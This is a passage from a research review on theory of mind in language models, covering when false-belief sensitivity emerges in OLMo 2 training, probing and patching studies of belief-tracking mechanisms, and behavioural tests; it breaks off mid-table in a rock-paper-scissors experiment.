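The 13B model averages 64% over all four conditions, about ten points below the score Trott and colleagues report for its base version. They tested that version after a further stage of pretraining on selected data, and they calculated word probabilities differently from Kouwenhoven and colleagues. Kouwenhoven and colleagues saw no clear change in accuracy during the further stage, so the cause of the gap is uncertain.

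### When sensitivity to belief appears

OLMo 2 learned grammar long before it learned to handle false beliefs. Kouwenhoven and colleagues measured grammar with BLiMP, which tests whether a model gives a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in each pair. According to the paper's appendix, the 7B model exceeded 80% on BLiMP within 25 billion training tokens (words or pieces of words). It needed at least 300 billion to stay above chance on the false-belief test.

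The paper's main text gives different figures. It puts the two milestones at 0.05% and 12.5% of the training data and describes the second as 25 times later, but these percentages differ by a factor of 250. The 0.05% is probably a misprint for 0.5%, which would make the ratio 25. It would also fit the appendix, since 0.5% of the model's 3.9 trillion training tokens is about 20 billion.

Belief sensitivity started late, and accuracy on the belief test then went up and down for the rest of training, while accuracy on grammar stayed high. In the 7B model, accuracy on false beliefs declined as training went on.

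*Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) compares OLMo 2 with Pythia to separate the effects of model size from those of the amount of training text. The Pythia models were trained on 299 billion tokens and the OLMo 2 models on about 4 to 5 trillion. Pythia stayed at chance at every size up to 12B. OLMo 2 1B also failed to improve, despite having more than ten times as much training text. Only the 7B and 13B versions of OLMo 2 improved, late in pretraining. Improvement therefore seems to require both a large enough model and enough text.

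This agrees with the timing in Kouwenhoven and colleagues' study, because Pythia's training ended at about the point where OLMo 2 7B began to perform above chance. It differs from the analysis of 41 models, in which only parameter count predicted accuracy, which rose by about 8 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. That analysis estimated separate effects for size and training volume, so it could have missed a benefit that depends on having both.

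Rivière and colleagues report that the 13B model's accuracy on false beliefs with an action verb is 0.295, well below the 0.542 in the table above. Their figure is an average over checkpoints from the whole of pretraining, and they spaced these checkpoints more closely near the beginning, which gives the early, less capable versions more weight. At the final checkpoint, they too found accuracy slightly above chance.

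Near the end of pretraining, the 13B model's accuracy abruptly rose on false beliefs with an action verb and fell on true beliefs with "thinks". In both cases, the model named the old location more often. For action verbs, at least, it seems to have become better at using what David saw. A general shift towards the old location could explain both changes, but it would also have reduced accuracy on true beliefs with an action verb, which was still about 0.9 at the end.

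### Facts of the scene and the second character

A reader who doesn't know where the wine was at the start or end of the story has little basis for working out what David believes about it. Rivière and colleagues therefore added factual questions, written as unfinished sentences such as "At the end of the story, the shovel was in the". During training, OLMo 2 13B learned to report an object's locations before it began to succeed on the belief test, and it generally did better on the location questions. One would expect this order if the model uses the facts of the scene to work out beliefs.

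Other answers fit this account less well. The 13B model could usually name the person who moved the object, but not the person who first put it in its place. It tended to name the mover in both cases, even when Rivière and colleagues reworded the questions so that they differed only in the location. In the wine story, the model can predict that David will look in the garage without being able to report that he put the wine there.

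The researchers then asked about Marta, who always knows that the wine is in the fridge because she moved it herself. When the passage ended with "Marta thinks the wine is in the", the 13B model favoured the garage. Rivière and colleagues estimated that "thinks" raised the odds of this wrong answer about ninefold compared with an action verb. The odds were also about two and a half times as high when David had missed the move, although his absence does not affect what Marta knows.

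The original test asks only about David, so a model could pass it by learning that stories in which someone is absent usually end with a search in the old place. Such a model would give the same answer whichever character the last sentence names, which is roughly the error the 13B model makes about Marta. To answer correctly for both characters, a model would have to keep separate track of what each one knows, as the small transformer trained by Ehrlich and colleagues mostly did for two artificial agents.

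### The effects of post-training

Language models go through post-training before most people use them. Post-training may include supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, and preference training, in which it learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Some models also train by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Hu and colleagues pointed out that an earlier study had found an advantage for post-trained models, but mostly by comparing models that also differed in size and architecture. The OLMo 2 releases allow a comparison between versions of the same model.

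Post-training helped OLMo 2 mainly on false-belief tasks. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found gains in the smaller models, especially after supervised fine-tuning and preference training. Post-training mostly had little effect on true-belief tasks, but accuracy there fell markedly for the 32B model, and for the 1B model with action verbs. Rivière and colleagues found that the 13B model improved most on false-belief tasks with an action verb, where "thinks" cannot cue the answer. Its scores with "thinks" hardly changed, so post-training did not correct its tendency to name the old location after that word.

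In the larger sample of 17 models, training on instructions also reduced the difference between "thinks" and action verbs, while training for reasoning increased it. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that reasoning training specialises models for false-belief questions with "thinks" and makes them worse at other cases. But they scored every model by its probabilities for the next word, so the reasoning models could not write out their reasoning before answering. The result therefore concerns immediate responses and may not apply to the models' normal use.

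Completing a sentence is also an unusual task for a model trained to answer questions. When Trott and colleagues rephrased the passages as questions for 21 instruction-trained models, average accuracy rose only from 59.4% to 62%, and the best models did not improve.

### Steering with a "think" vector

Kouwenhoven and colleagues used steering to test whether an activation pattern connected with "thinks" affects the answers of the instruction-trained version of OLMo 2 7B. For each pair of passages that differed only in the last sentence, they subtracted the activations for the "goes" version from those for the "thinks" version. The average difference is the *think vector*. They added it to the model's activations in some runs and subtracted it in others. They calculated the vector for each story from the other 11 stories, so it could not carry information about that story's locations.

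The clearest effects came from layers 10 to 12. When the last sentence had an action verb, adding the vector made the model more accurate on false beliefs and less accurate on true ones. Subtracting it had the opposite effect. When the last sentence contained "thinks", subtracting the vector reduced accuracy on false beliefs and raised it on true ones. Adding it to these passages barely changed accuracy on true beliefs and slightly lowered it on false ones, where it had been near 100%.

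The experiment shows that the vector influences the model's answers, and that much of the effect of "thinks" does not depend on the word being in the passage. It does not show that the vector represents a belief, because adding it makes the model more likely to name the old location whether or not David watched the move. A representation of David's belief should depend on what he saw. The vector may represent the choice of answer more directly. The model names the old location more often after "thinks", so the difference between the two sets of activations could include a general tendency to name an object's earlier location.

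### Changing the training data

Most of this evidence is correlational, showing what a model could do after a certain amount of training but not which texts made the difference. Pythia and OLMo 2 differ in their data and design as well as in the number of training tokens. Even within one training run, several things change together, because developers usually make the weight updates smaller as training goes on. Kouwenhoven and colleagues say that testing their explanation would require pretraining models on data without standard false-belief stories. Hu and colleagues propose testing which kinds of language in pretraining improve theory of mind.

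No published study appears to have done this by removing mental-state language or false-belief stories from a model's pretraining data. Nor does any appear to have traced a model's answers on these passages to particular training documents. The closest experiments give a finished model further training on stories about beliefs.

*Explore Theory-of-Mind* (Sclar, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that generates stories and tracks what each character knows. Characters can move objects, talk in private, watch in secret or miss an event because they are distracted. The program searches for sequences of events that a given language model gets wrong, and another model turns them into natural prose. Training Llama 3.1 8B on these stories raised its accuracy on ToMi, an established false-belief test, by 27 percentage points.

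Sclar and colleagues distinguish questions that require a model to consider what someone knows from those it can answer by tracking objects. They found that a training set needs many stories that raise the first kind of question to improve a model's theory of mind. They also argue that naturally occurring text and randomly generated stories are both unlikely to contain many of these. This could help explain why OLMo 2 needed hundreds of billions of tokens to perform above chance, although nobody has measured how common such stories are in its training data.

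Improvement on one test may not extend to others. In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, Sarangi and Salam (2025) used reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to train seven versions of a 7B Qwen2.5 model, one for each combination of three sets of belief questions. One of the sets came from Sclar and colleagues' program. Accuracy on a set of questions about conversations rose from 27% to 91.5% after training on that set. The seven versions scored between 56.9% and 61.8% on OpenToM, a set of stories that none of them had trained on. The original model had scored 59.2% when asked to reason step by step.

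One of the training sets contained chains of beliefs, such as what Anne thinks Sally thinks. The original model's accuracy fell from 66% for one person's belief to 34% for a chain of four. After the model was trained on chains of up to three, its accuracy rose with length, from 73% for one belief to 94% for four. A model that worked through the chain one person at a time should make more mistakes on longer chains. Sarangi and Salam conclude that the trained model had learned to exploit regularities in how the stories were generated.

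The gains that Sclar and colleagues report may be similarly narrow, because ToMi uses simple stories of a kind that their program also generates. The experiments also used models already trained on a vast amount of human writing, so they show how further training changes an agent model but give little information about how pretraining produced it.

Another approach is to pretrain a model on much less text. *BabyReasoningBench* (Dhole, 2026) tested two small models trained on 10 million and 100 million words of text suited to young children. On a version of the Sally-Anne test, both got 7 of 11 questions right. On a similar test with a different story, the smaller model got 4 of 11 right and the larger one got 7. If each question had two options, random guessing would get at least 7 right about 27% of the time, so these results are weak evidence for any sensitivity to belief. The tasks also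 lack a true-belief control.

Developers can remove a particular kind of content from pretraining. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical content from training text to prevent models from learning medicine. They found that filtering individual tokens did less damage to other abilities than leaving out whole documents. With the filter, their largest models would need about 7,000 times as much computing power to learn the same amount about medicine.

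A similar filter could remove sentences with "thinks" and "believes". If the effect of "thinks" comes from how writers use the word, a model trained without those sentences should lose the effect. When the passage ends with an action verb, the model might still distinguish a David who watched the move from one who was out. The filter would keep sentences such as "He went to the hall for his keys, but she had moved them to the study", which show someone acting on a false belief without naming it. Removing these as well would test whether a model can learn to expect such actions without examples, but a filter would have to recognise false beliefs to find these sentences.

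## Probes and interventions inside language models

Researchers have applied linear probes and causal interventions to trained models to find out how a model gets from the story to the prediction that David will look in the garage. Filtering the training text could only show which sentences a model needs to learn from before it can make that prediction.

Much of this work concerns *attention*, the part of a transformer that moves information from one token to another. The transformer holds a list of numbers for every token, and each layer adds to these lists. A layer contains several attention heads. Each head computes one list, the query, for the current token and another, the key, for every token so far. It gives each of those tokens a weight proportional to

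exp(q · k / √d).

Here q · k is the sum of the products of corresponding numbers in the query and the key, and d is how many numbers each contains. The head then copies information mainly from the tokens with the largest weights. Answering false-belief questions depends heavily on this step, because the model has to move information about who saw what from the middle of the story to the end of the question.

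### Two beliefs about a milk pitcher

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) looked for beliefs in the attention heads of Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model. In one of their stories, Noor, a barista, fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker then replaces the oat milk with almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. The researchers followed each version with a statement that the pitcher contains either oat milk or almond milk. They labelled the statement twice, once by whether Noor would believe it and once by whether an omniscient reader would.

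They then trained probes to predict both labels from each head's output at the last token. Probes on many heads, in all but the earliest layers, predicted the reader's belief accurately. Probes on most heads predicted Noor's belief no better than chance, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were right more than 80% of the time.

Noor believes a true statement if she saw the swap and a false one if she missed it, so her belief depends on both whether the statement is true and whether she saw the swap. If a head recorded these two facts separately, a linear probe, which can only compute a weighted sum, would get at most three of the four combinations right, or 75% if the combinations are equally common. A score above 80% therefore suggests that these heads already encode the two facts in combination. The combination is simple, however, because whether Noor saw her coworker is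 explicit in the story.

Zhu and colleagues also trained a probe to sort the cases into all four combinations of the two beliefs. This test is easier in one respect, because a head that recorded the two facts separately would pass it.

To see whether the model uses this information, they chose the heads with the most accurate probes and shifted their outputs in a fixed direction while the model answered two-option questions. One direction raised the estimated probability, according to the probe, that Noor believed the statement. Another lowered the estimated probability that the reader believed it. A third, the joint direction, came from the four-way probe and corresponded to a statement that Noor believes and the reader does not. The table gives results for Mistral and for DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat, another small model. "Both" is the share of scenarios in which the model answered correctly both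 when the character saw the change and when the character did not.

| Steering in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues | Mistral: saw change | Mistral: missed it | Mistral: both | DeepSeek: saw change | DeepSeek: missed it | DeepSeek: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 33% | 31% | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| Random direction | 97% | 33% | 32% | 72% | 49% | 40% |
| Towards the character's belief | 96% | 30% | 29% | 73% | 50% | 42% |
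| Away from the reader's belief | 84% | 49% | 41% | 65% | 46% | 44% |
| Joint direction | 85% | 66% | 58% | 63% | 74% | 38% |

Steering Mistral towards the character's belief had almost no effect on its answers, although a probe along that direction could decode the belief. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a stronger signal about the true state of the world overpowered the steering. Steering along the joint direction did change the answers, doubling Mistral's accuracy on false beliefs.

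Much of that gain could come from a general push towards the outdated answer. If every wrong answer counts as a choice of the other option, the joint direction multiplied Mistral's odds of naming the outdated state by about 3.9 when the character had missed the change and by about 3.4 when the character had seen it. Before steering, Mistral distinguished the two versions to some extent but leaned heavily towards the true state. A push that ignored what the character saw would therefore have improved its scores, much as the "think" vector did for OLMo 2 on false beliefs. In DeepSeek, accuracy on false beliefs rose by 27 points, but the share of scenarios with both answers right barely changed, so steering mostly replaced one kind of error with another.

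The directions carried over to other questions. With the joint direction from the belief questions, Mistral's accuracy in predicting what a mistaken character would do rose from 30% to 40%, while its accuracy for informed characters fell only from 92% to 90%. Its accuracy in working out a mistaken character's belief from her actions rose from 22% to 38%, but its accuracy for informed characters fell by 18 points. Zhu and colleagues also found that the words in the story that most affected the activations along these directions were mainly those describing the character's aim and first action, the event that changed the situation, and whether the character noticed it. A system would need these words to work out the belief, but it would also need them to apply a cruder rule about who was watching.

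### How one model looks up a belief

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traced how information about characters gets from a story to the model's answer, mainly in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In the standard story, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The correct answer is "coffee" if the question is what Carla believes the cup contains, but "unknown" if it is what Bob believes, because Bob did not see Carla fill it.

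According to Prakash and colleagues, the model finds Carla's answer in five steps:

1. It marks each character, object and drink as the first or second of its kind. Carla is the second character, the cup is the second object and coffee is the second drink. These marks are *ordering IDs*, patterns of activation that do not depend on which name or drink the story uses.
2. At the word "coffee", attention brings together the IDs of Carla and the cup and places them beside coffee's own ID. This binds the character, the object and the drink.
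3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, copies of their IDs move to the last token of the prompt, the colon after "Answer".
4. Attention at the colon matches these copies with the ones at "coffee" and brings back coffee's ID. The colon now carries the information "second drink", but not yet "coffee".
5. A second match uses "second drink" to find the word itself, and the model answers "coffee".

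Steps 4 and 5 have the same form, which Prakash and colleagues call a *lookback*. It works like a cloakroom ticket. The attendant pins one half to the coat, gives the other to the owner, and later matches the halves to find the coat. In the binding lookback of step 4, each half holds the IDs of both Carla and the cup, and the coat stands for the drink's ID. In the answer lookback of step 5, each half holds a copy of the drink's ID, and the coat stands for the drink's name.

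### Testing the lookbacks

Prakash and colleagues tested each step by patching, using 80 pairs of stories. For the last step, they paired the original story with one in which Carla acts first and fills the cup with tea. The question was the same, so the answer to the second story is tea, the first drink in that story. They copied the activations at the colon from the second story into the model's run on the original.

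When they did this after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases, as expected, since the colon by then carried the second story's answer. When they copied activations from layers 34 to 52 instead, the model answered "beer". This is the answer one gets by taking the information "first drink" from the second story and looking it up in the first, and it is not the correct answer to either story. The result is hard to explain unless the colon carries the drink's place in the order before it carries the drink's name. A general push towards one answer could account for much of Zhu and colleagues' result, but it would not lead us to expect this one.

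To test the binding, the researchers reversed the order of the story's two main sentences. They replaced the activations at "beer" and "coffee" in the original story with the activations at the same words in the reversed one. The drinks were unchanged, but each now carried the IDs that had belonged to the other. Replacing the activations between layers 33 and 38 changed the model's answer from "coffee" to "beer".

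The researchers also changed the IDs at their source, the names and containers, in layers 20 to 34. This flipped the model's answer only when they held the activations at the drinks fixed. Otherwise the new IDs spread to both the drinks and the question, so the copies in those two places still matched.

### When one character can see another

In other versions, the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions but she cannot observe his. Bob should then know that the cup contains coffee, although he had nothing to do with it. The binding alone would not give this answer, because the activations at "coffee" carry Carla's ID, not Bob's.

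Prakash and colleagues propose a third lookback for this case. The model creates a *visibility ID* at the sentence about who can see whom. One copy stays there, and another moves to the question's tokens. When the copies match, the question's tokens receive information about the person Bob was watching. This is probably Carla's ordering ID, which would let the model use her binding to answer for Bob, but the stories had only two characters, too few to confirm this.

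The test paired stories in which a character could not see the other's actions with stories in which the character could. Copying activations at the visibility sentence changed the answer from "unknown" to the drink, but only in layers 10 to 23. Copying them at the question and answer tokens worked only after layer 31. In the layers between, the answer changed only when both sets of activations were copied. The ticket explains why both were needed. In those layers, the model has already made both halves of the ticket but has not yet matched them, so if only one half is replaced, the two no longer match.

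### How much of this concerns beliefs

These interventions are the most precise evidence available about how a large language model answers a question about a character. The researchers predicted specific changes in the answer, including one that copying an answer could not produce. They report the same mechanism in Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and in the set of stories that includes the one about Noor. They tested only examples that the model had answered correctly, so the results do not explain its mistakes.

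The binding lookback does not seem to be specific to beliefs. If the characters cannot see each other, what Carla believes the cup contains is the same as what she put in it, so the same lookup would answer both questions. Qin Dai and colleagues had already found ordering IDs when studying how language models connect things with their attributes. The visibility lookback is closer to an agent model, because it gives one character access to another's information only when he is described as watching.

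The restaurant stories also contain no false beliefs. Nobody replaces the beer or moves the cup, so Bob and Carla either know what a container holds or have no belief about it. The prompt also included a rule that characters form beliefs only by acting or by observing an action, and an instruction to answer "unknown" when a character has no belief. An observer of Sally and Anne has to supply the connection between seeing and believing without being told. Prakash and colleagues show how the model applies that connection, but their main experiment does not show that it would do so without the prompt's instructions.

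### Sparse weights and word order

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity* that theory of mind in many language models depends on a tiny set of weights connected with how a transformer represents word order. This is the strongest claim that architecture shapes the ability, but it depends on whether those weights matter for theory of mind in particular.

To find the weights, they fed the models stories about beliefs and measured how sensitive the error on the final word was to each weight. The measure is

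Fᵢ = (1/n) Σⱼ gᵢⱼ²,

where gᵢⱼ is the rate at which the error on story j changes as weight i changes, and n is the number of stories. They selected the most sensitive weights in each matrix, dropped those that also mattered for predicting ordinary web text, and set the rest to the average of the matrix's other weights. The selection never exceeded 0.005% of a matrix. For each model, they tried up to 25 sizes of selection and reported the one that reduced theory-of-mind scores most.

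The test used two kinds of story. In one, a character finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". In the other, somebody moves an object while its owner is away. Each kind had a false-belief version and three controls, such as one in which somebody tells the character the truth. Changing the selected weights lowered the average score across 14 Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models from 57% to 46%. Changing the same number of randomly chosen weights had virtually no effect.

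General damage to language processing would explain most of this. Wu and colleagues found that the altered models were worse at repeating a passage word for word, especially a long one. Most models also did worse on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. Their perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, usually rose modestly. In Llama 3 8B it rose from 6.1 to 7.5.

The published scores for individual versions of the test are further evidence that the weights do not serve reasoning about false beliefs in particular. If they did, accuracy should have fallen more on false beliefs than on the controls. Averaged over the 14 models, it fell by about a fifth on both, from 41% to 32% on false beliefs and from 63% to 50% on the controls. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on the mislabelled bag barely changed when the character had a false belief (68.5% to 67%), but dropped from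 94.5% to 69% when somebody had told the character what was inside. In the instruction-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on false beliefs about the bag rose from 18.5% to 54.5%.

The comparison with random weights cannot rule out general damage either. Wu and colleagues chose weights that strongly affect the last word of a story, and most random weights do not. A fairer comparison would select weights in the same way for stories with the same form but no beliefs, such as Zaitchik's story about the outdated photograph. MMLU scores dropped more on moral scenarios and logical fallacies than on global facts, which Wu and colleagues take as a sign of a link with theory of mind. But those two kinds of questions also require a model to relate parts of a longer text.

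### What rotary encoding contributes

The models that lost accuracy all use *rotary positional encoding*. This method splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane, and rotates it by an angle proportional to the token's position. If a pair rotates by ω per position, the query at position i rotates by iω and the key at position j by jω. Their match then depends on the difference, (j − i)ω, so a head can respond to the distance between two tokens. The value of ω is larger for some pairs than for others.

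Activations in these models are strongest at certain turning speeds, and the weights Wu and colleagues selected were concentrated near the same speeds. Altering these weights changed how the models attended to the first token. Attention heads often attend strongly to this token when no other token matches the query well, which keeps them from copying irrelevant information. After the change, the average angle between the queries and the first token's key rose from 66.5 to 69.2 degrees, which weakened the match. In one layer, more than 30% of these concentrations of attention shifted noticeably. In an example from Llama 3 8B, a head that had attended to words such as "the" and "of" began attending to commas.

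This is a plausible explanation of how a small change can disturb a large network, but it is mostly about attention in general. Rotary encoding changes the angle with the first token by only about 0.1 degrees, so the measured damage depends little on a token's position in the text. The damage should also affect more than beliefs, because lookbacks and copying a passage both require queries and keys to match. Damage to the matrices that produce queries and keys could therefore impair belief questions, their controls and verbatim repetition together, and all three were impaired.

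Wu and colleagues tested one model without rotary encoding, Jamba-1.5-Mini. None of the sets of weights they selected lowered its score when changed, and in the reported case the score rose from 61.8% to 63.4%. However, Jamba combines attention with another kind of layer, called Mamba, so it differs from the other models in more than its treatment of word order. Before they changed any weights, Jamba also scored higher than 11 of the 14 models with rotary encoding, so a model can evidently reach this level without rotary encoding. Architecture seems to affect which weights a model depends on, but these results give no reason to think that rotary encoding is the source of a model's expectations about people.

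### Components shared with pragmatic language

The components that a language model uses to answer belief questions may also serve other tasks. A natural candidate is *pragmatics*, the part of language understanding that goes beyond the literal meaning of words. Someone who says "lovely weather" in a thunderstorm is probably being ironic, and a listener who recognises this seems to rely on a sense of what the speaker believes and intends.

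Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, tested 48 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on 22 sets of theory-of-mind questions and 16 sets about pragmatics. The models' average scores in the two areas had a correlation of 0.68, so each accounts for a little under half of the variation in the other. Larger models tend to be better at everything, which could produce such a correlation by itself. The researchers therefore predicted pragmatics scores while adjusting for a model's size and whether it had been fine-tuned. Theory-of-mind scores improved the predictions more than scores on grammar and sentence inference did. The researchers could not also adjust for model family because their statistical model failed to fit.

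Tsvilodub and colleagues then looked for shared components in 20 of the models with a method neuroscientists use to find brain regions involved in theory of mind. The method compares brain activity during stories about false beliefs with activity during stories about outdated photographs. The team used GPT-5 to write many new stories like these. In one, Mia moves Tom's keys while he is out running. In a control story, a transit agency changes a bus route after printing the schedule. Other sets covered economic games, moral judgments and a speaker's intentions.

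For each unit in a model (one number in a layer's output), they tested whether its activation differed between the two kinds of story. They then set the most selective units to zero, up to 1% of the total, and measured accuracy again. For comparison, they did the same with an equal number of the least selective units. The table gives the estimated loss of performance, averaged over models and over eight ways of choosing the units.

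| Comparison by Tsvilodub and colleagues | Estimated loss | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of mind: selective units removed, compared with intact model | 0.25 | 0.14 to 0.35 |
| Theory of mind: selective units removed, compared with unselective units removed | 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.11 |
| Pragmatics: selective units removed, compared with intact model | 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.39 |
| Pragmatics: selective units removed, compared with unselective units removed | 0.07 | 0.02 to 0.12 |
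| Grammar and inference: selective units removed, compared with intact model | 0.13 | −0.10 to 0.35 |
| Loss on pragmatics beyond the loss on grammar and inference | 0.17 | −0.07 to 0.41 |

These numbers appear to be differences in log-odds, the usual scale for this type of analysis. If so, a loss of 0.25 would take a model from 60% accuracy to about 54%. Removing the selective units lowered theory-of-mind performance by 0.25, and removing the unselective ones lowered it by about 0.19, so most of the loss has little to do with selectivity. The remaining 0.06, which is specific to the selective units, is about one and a half percentage points of accuracy.

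Tsvilodub and colleagues describe their evidence for shared components as suggestive. The effects on theory of mind and pragmatics are reliable but small, and the study does not establish that the components are social. Performance on grammar and inference did not reliably fall, but the estimate is so imprecise that the true loss could be as large as that on pragmatics. The results also depended on how the researchers chose the units, with most of the effect coming from those selected with the false-belief stories and the economic games. The units selected with stories about a speaker's intentions, which should have been the most relevant to pragmatics, did no more damage than the unselective units.

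Tsvilodub and colleagues also gave some of the models an *entity-tracking* task, which requires following objects as their situation changes. Removing the selective units affected this task about as much as it affected theory of mind and pragmatics, while its effects on other tasks were less consistent. The shared components may therefore keep track of which things go together, whether or not the task involves a mind. The binding lookback is one such mechanism, and the damage that Wu and colleagues caused to verbatim repetition would fit the same explanation.

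### Characters and users

The people in all these experiments are characters in a text that describes what they see and do, but a chatbot's user rarely gives such a description. To represent the user's age, education or purpose, the model would have to infer them from how the person writes, as Karvonen's chess model inferred players' skill from their moves. Researchers can train probes for these attributes on labelled conversations, then steer the model along the probes' directions to see whether its replies change.

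If a probe is trained on conversations that a language model wrote while playing, say, an elderly user, it may learn that model's stereotype of elderly people. It could then be highly accurate on similar conversations but often wrong about real people. Steering would not reveal the problem, because a stereotype can influence replies as much as an accurate estimate can. Only conversations with real users whose age is known could show whether the estimate is correct.

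### Clues to where the mechanisms come from

The four studies found structures that affect a model's answers, but none tracked its probe directions, lookbacks or selective units through training to find out how they arose. Zhu and colleagues list this as a question for future work.

Prakash and colleagues suggest why training might produce lookbacks. A language model processes text in order, so it processes a story before the question that follows. Leaving labelled information at certain words and retrieving it when a question makes it relevant is more efficient than working out every character's belief about every object in advance. On this explanation, lookbacks arise because the architecture allows them and they help with next-word prediction, and neither the architecture nor the prediction task has to contain anything about minds.

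An experiment they cite supports part of this explanation. Yiwei Wu, Atticus Geiger and Raphaël Millière trained a transformer on symbolic programs that required it to track the values of variables. The model began with shallow rules and, after three distinct phases, arrived at a systematic way of binding variables to values. A transformer can therefore learn binding without training on human stories. But it would still have to learn that a person who did not see a change will not know about it, unless the prompt supplies that rule.

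Before instruction training, Qwen2.5-14B answered 87% of questions about the restaurant stories correctly when the story did not mention who could see whom, but only 43% when it did. The instruction-trained version scored 96% and 91%. Pretraining may thus have supplied most of the binding, while instruction training added much of the ability to use information about what characters see. But the prompt consists largely of instructions, which a model without instruction training may fail to follow.

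Applying the interventions during training could help separate these explanations. The instruction-trained version of OLMo 2 32B correctly answered 81% of the questions that lacked visibility information and 68% of those that included it, just short of the standard that Prakash and colleagues set for the models they analysed. Patching the activations at "beer" and "coffee" in its published checkpoints would show when the binding lookback appears. Patching those at the visibility sentence would show whether the model acquires the visibility lookback during pretraining or only when it learns to follow instructions.

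## Behavioural tests of language models

Probing or patching a language model requires access to its activations, which developers of commercial models rarely give to outsiders. A behavioural test needs only the model's answers, so researchers can use one on almost any model. A high score is evidence of an accurate agent model only if a less accurate one would have scored lower.

### The dispute over false-belief tests

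In 2018, Aida Nematzadeh and colleagues adapted false-belief tests for question-answering networks, earlier systems that read a short text and answer questions about it. Every network they tested failed, and accuracy fell further when they added irrelevant sentences to the stories.

Five years later, the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that large language models could pass such tests without being trained for them. According to Hu and colleagues, he compared the results of 11 models with those of children in earlier studies, and GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) report in *Understanding Large Language Models* that a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote 40 new tasks for the study, to prevent models from answering from memory. Kosinski concluded that either theory of mind had emerged in language models or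 the classic tests do not measure it in people.

Tomer Ullman found that small changes to the stories could make models fail tests they had passed. In one of Kosinski's stories, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She has never seen the bag before and cannot see inside it, so after reading the label she should believe that it contains chocolate. In Ullman's version, the bag is made of transparent plastic. Sam still reads the label, but she can see the popcorn, so she should believe that the bag contains popcorn. GPT-3.5 and several other models that had passed the original test still answered "chocolate". A model would make this error if it had learned to associate misleading labels with false beliefs and ignored what Sam could see.

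Natalie Shapira and colleagues found similar failures across a wide range of tests. In one of their stories, a hard drive labelled as video contains audio files, and an engineer's boss tells her to ignore the label. She should then believe the drive contains audio, although the story still has every feature of a standard false-belief test.

In 2024, James Strachan and colleagues gave many established tests to language models and people. GPT-4 matched or exceeded people on tests of false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection. But the tests came from earlier publications, so GPT-4's training data probably included many of them, a problem known as *contamination*. Contamination does not fully explain such results. Keller and Eisenmann report that language models still scored above chance on a test that Zhuang Chen and colleagues wrote from scratch, although GPT-4 scored about 10 percentage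 points below people.

The early models had therefore learned something that carried over to new stories, but it often failed when a detail changed what a character could know.

### Right and wrong answers for other reasons

Hu and colleagues think the two sides were partly using different standards. Researchers who reported success had mostly checked whether models gave the same answers as people, while those who reported failure wanted to know whether models computed the answers in the same way. For example, a program could answer multiplication problems by looking them up in a table, adding a new entry after every mistake, and get better at the problems people gave it without learning to multiply.

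They warn that something similar, which they call *training away*, can happen with closed models. When researchers publish or submit items that a model fails, the developer may train the model on those items. The model then passes them, but outsiders cannot tell whether it has improved more generally. New items do not fully solve this problem, because the developer can train on those too once it has them. Hu and colleagues recommend testing open models whose weights stay fixed.

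A model can also answer a new item correctly by using general knowledge about objects. Suppose Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen, and Sally moves it to the bedroom while Anne is away. A model might predict that Anne will look in the kitchen only because people usually keep forks there. Swapping the two rooms would expose this, since the correct answer would then be the bedroom.

Failures can be equally misleading. A model that gives the wrong answer about the transparent bag may not know that people can see through transparent plastic, or may not apply this fact to the story. Keller and Eisenmann cite a 2025 study by Pi and colleagues, who spelled out such implications in Ullman's altered stories and found that many of the models' errors disappeared. Strachan and colleagues found that people also did worse on altered stories, although models did much worse than people.

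The wording of a story can mislead too. The hard-drive story introduces the label with "yet, confusingly", which suggests that somebody is about to be confused. Readers assume that writers include details for a reason, so saying that Sam cannot smell or taste the contents of a transparent bag may suggest that she has to rely on the label. Someone watching Sam in a room would not get these hints.

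Hu and colleagues therefore recommend control conditions for the other skills an item requires. For the transparent bag, a researcher could ask the model whether a person looking at it would see popcorn. A wrong answer would show that the error lies in the model's knowledge of plastic rather than its knowledge of beliefs. The cause would make little difference to someone relying on the model's prediction about Sam, which would still be wrong, but it matters to a researcher who wants to know what the model has learned or a developer who wants to correct it.

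### Predicting an opponent and acting on the prediction

Kosinski, Ullman and Strachan all treated the model as an onlooker that answers questions. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that such tests measure only *literal* theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, and not *functional* theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to others. Psychologists usually assume that people who can predict someone's next move will use that prediction when choosing their own, but Riemer and colleagues argue that researchers cannot assume this about language models.

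They measure literal theory of mind by how far a model's predictions differ from the other agent's actions, and functional theory of mind by the model's regret compared with the best possible strategy against that agent.

In Riemer and colleagues' simplest experiment, a language model plays 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always makes the same move. A win is worth 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. A player who notices that the opponent always plays rock, for example, can win every remaining round with paper. For comparison, the researchers wrote a simple program that predicts the opponent's move by counting its past moves and learns by trial which replies earn the most. They also calculated the regret each player would have had if it had always chosen the winning reply to its own prediction.

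| Player | Opponent's moves predicted | Regret per round if it had acted on its predictions | Actual regret per round |
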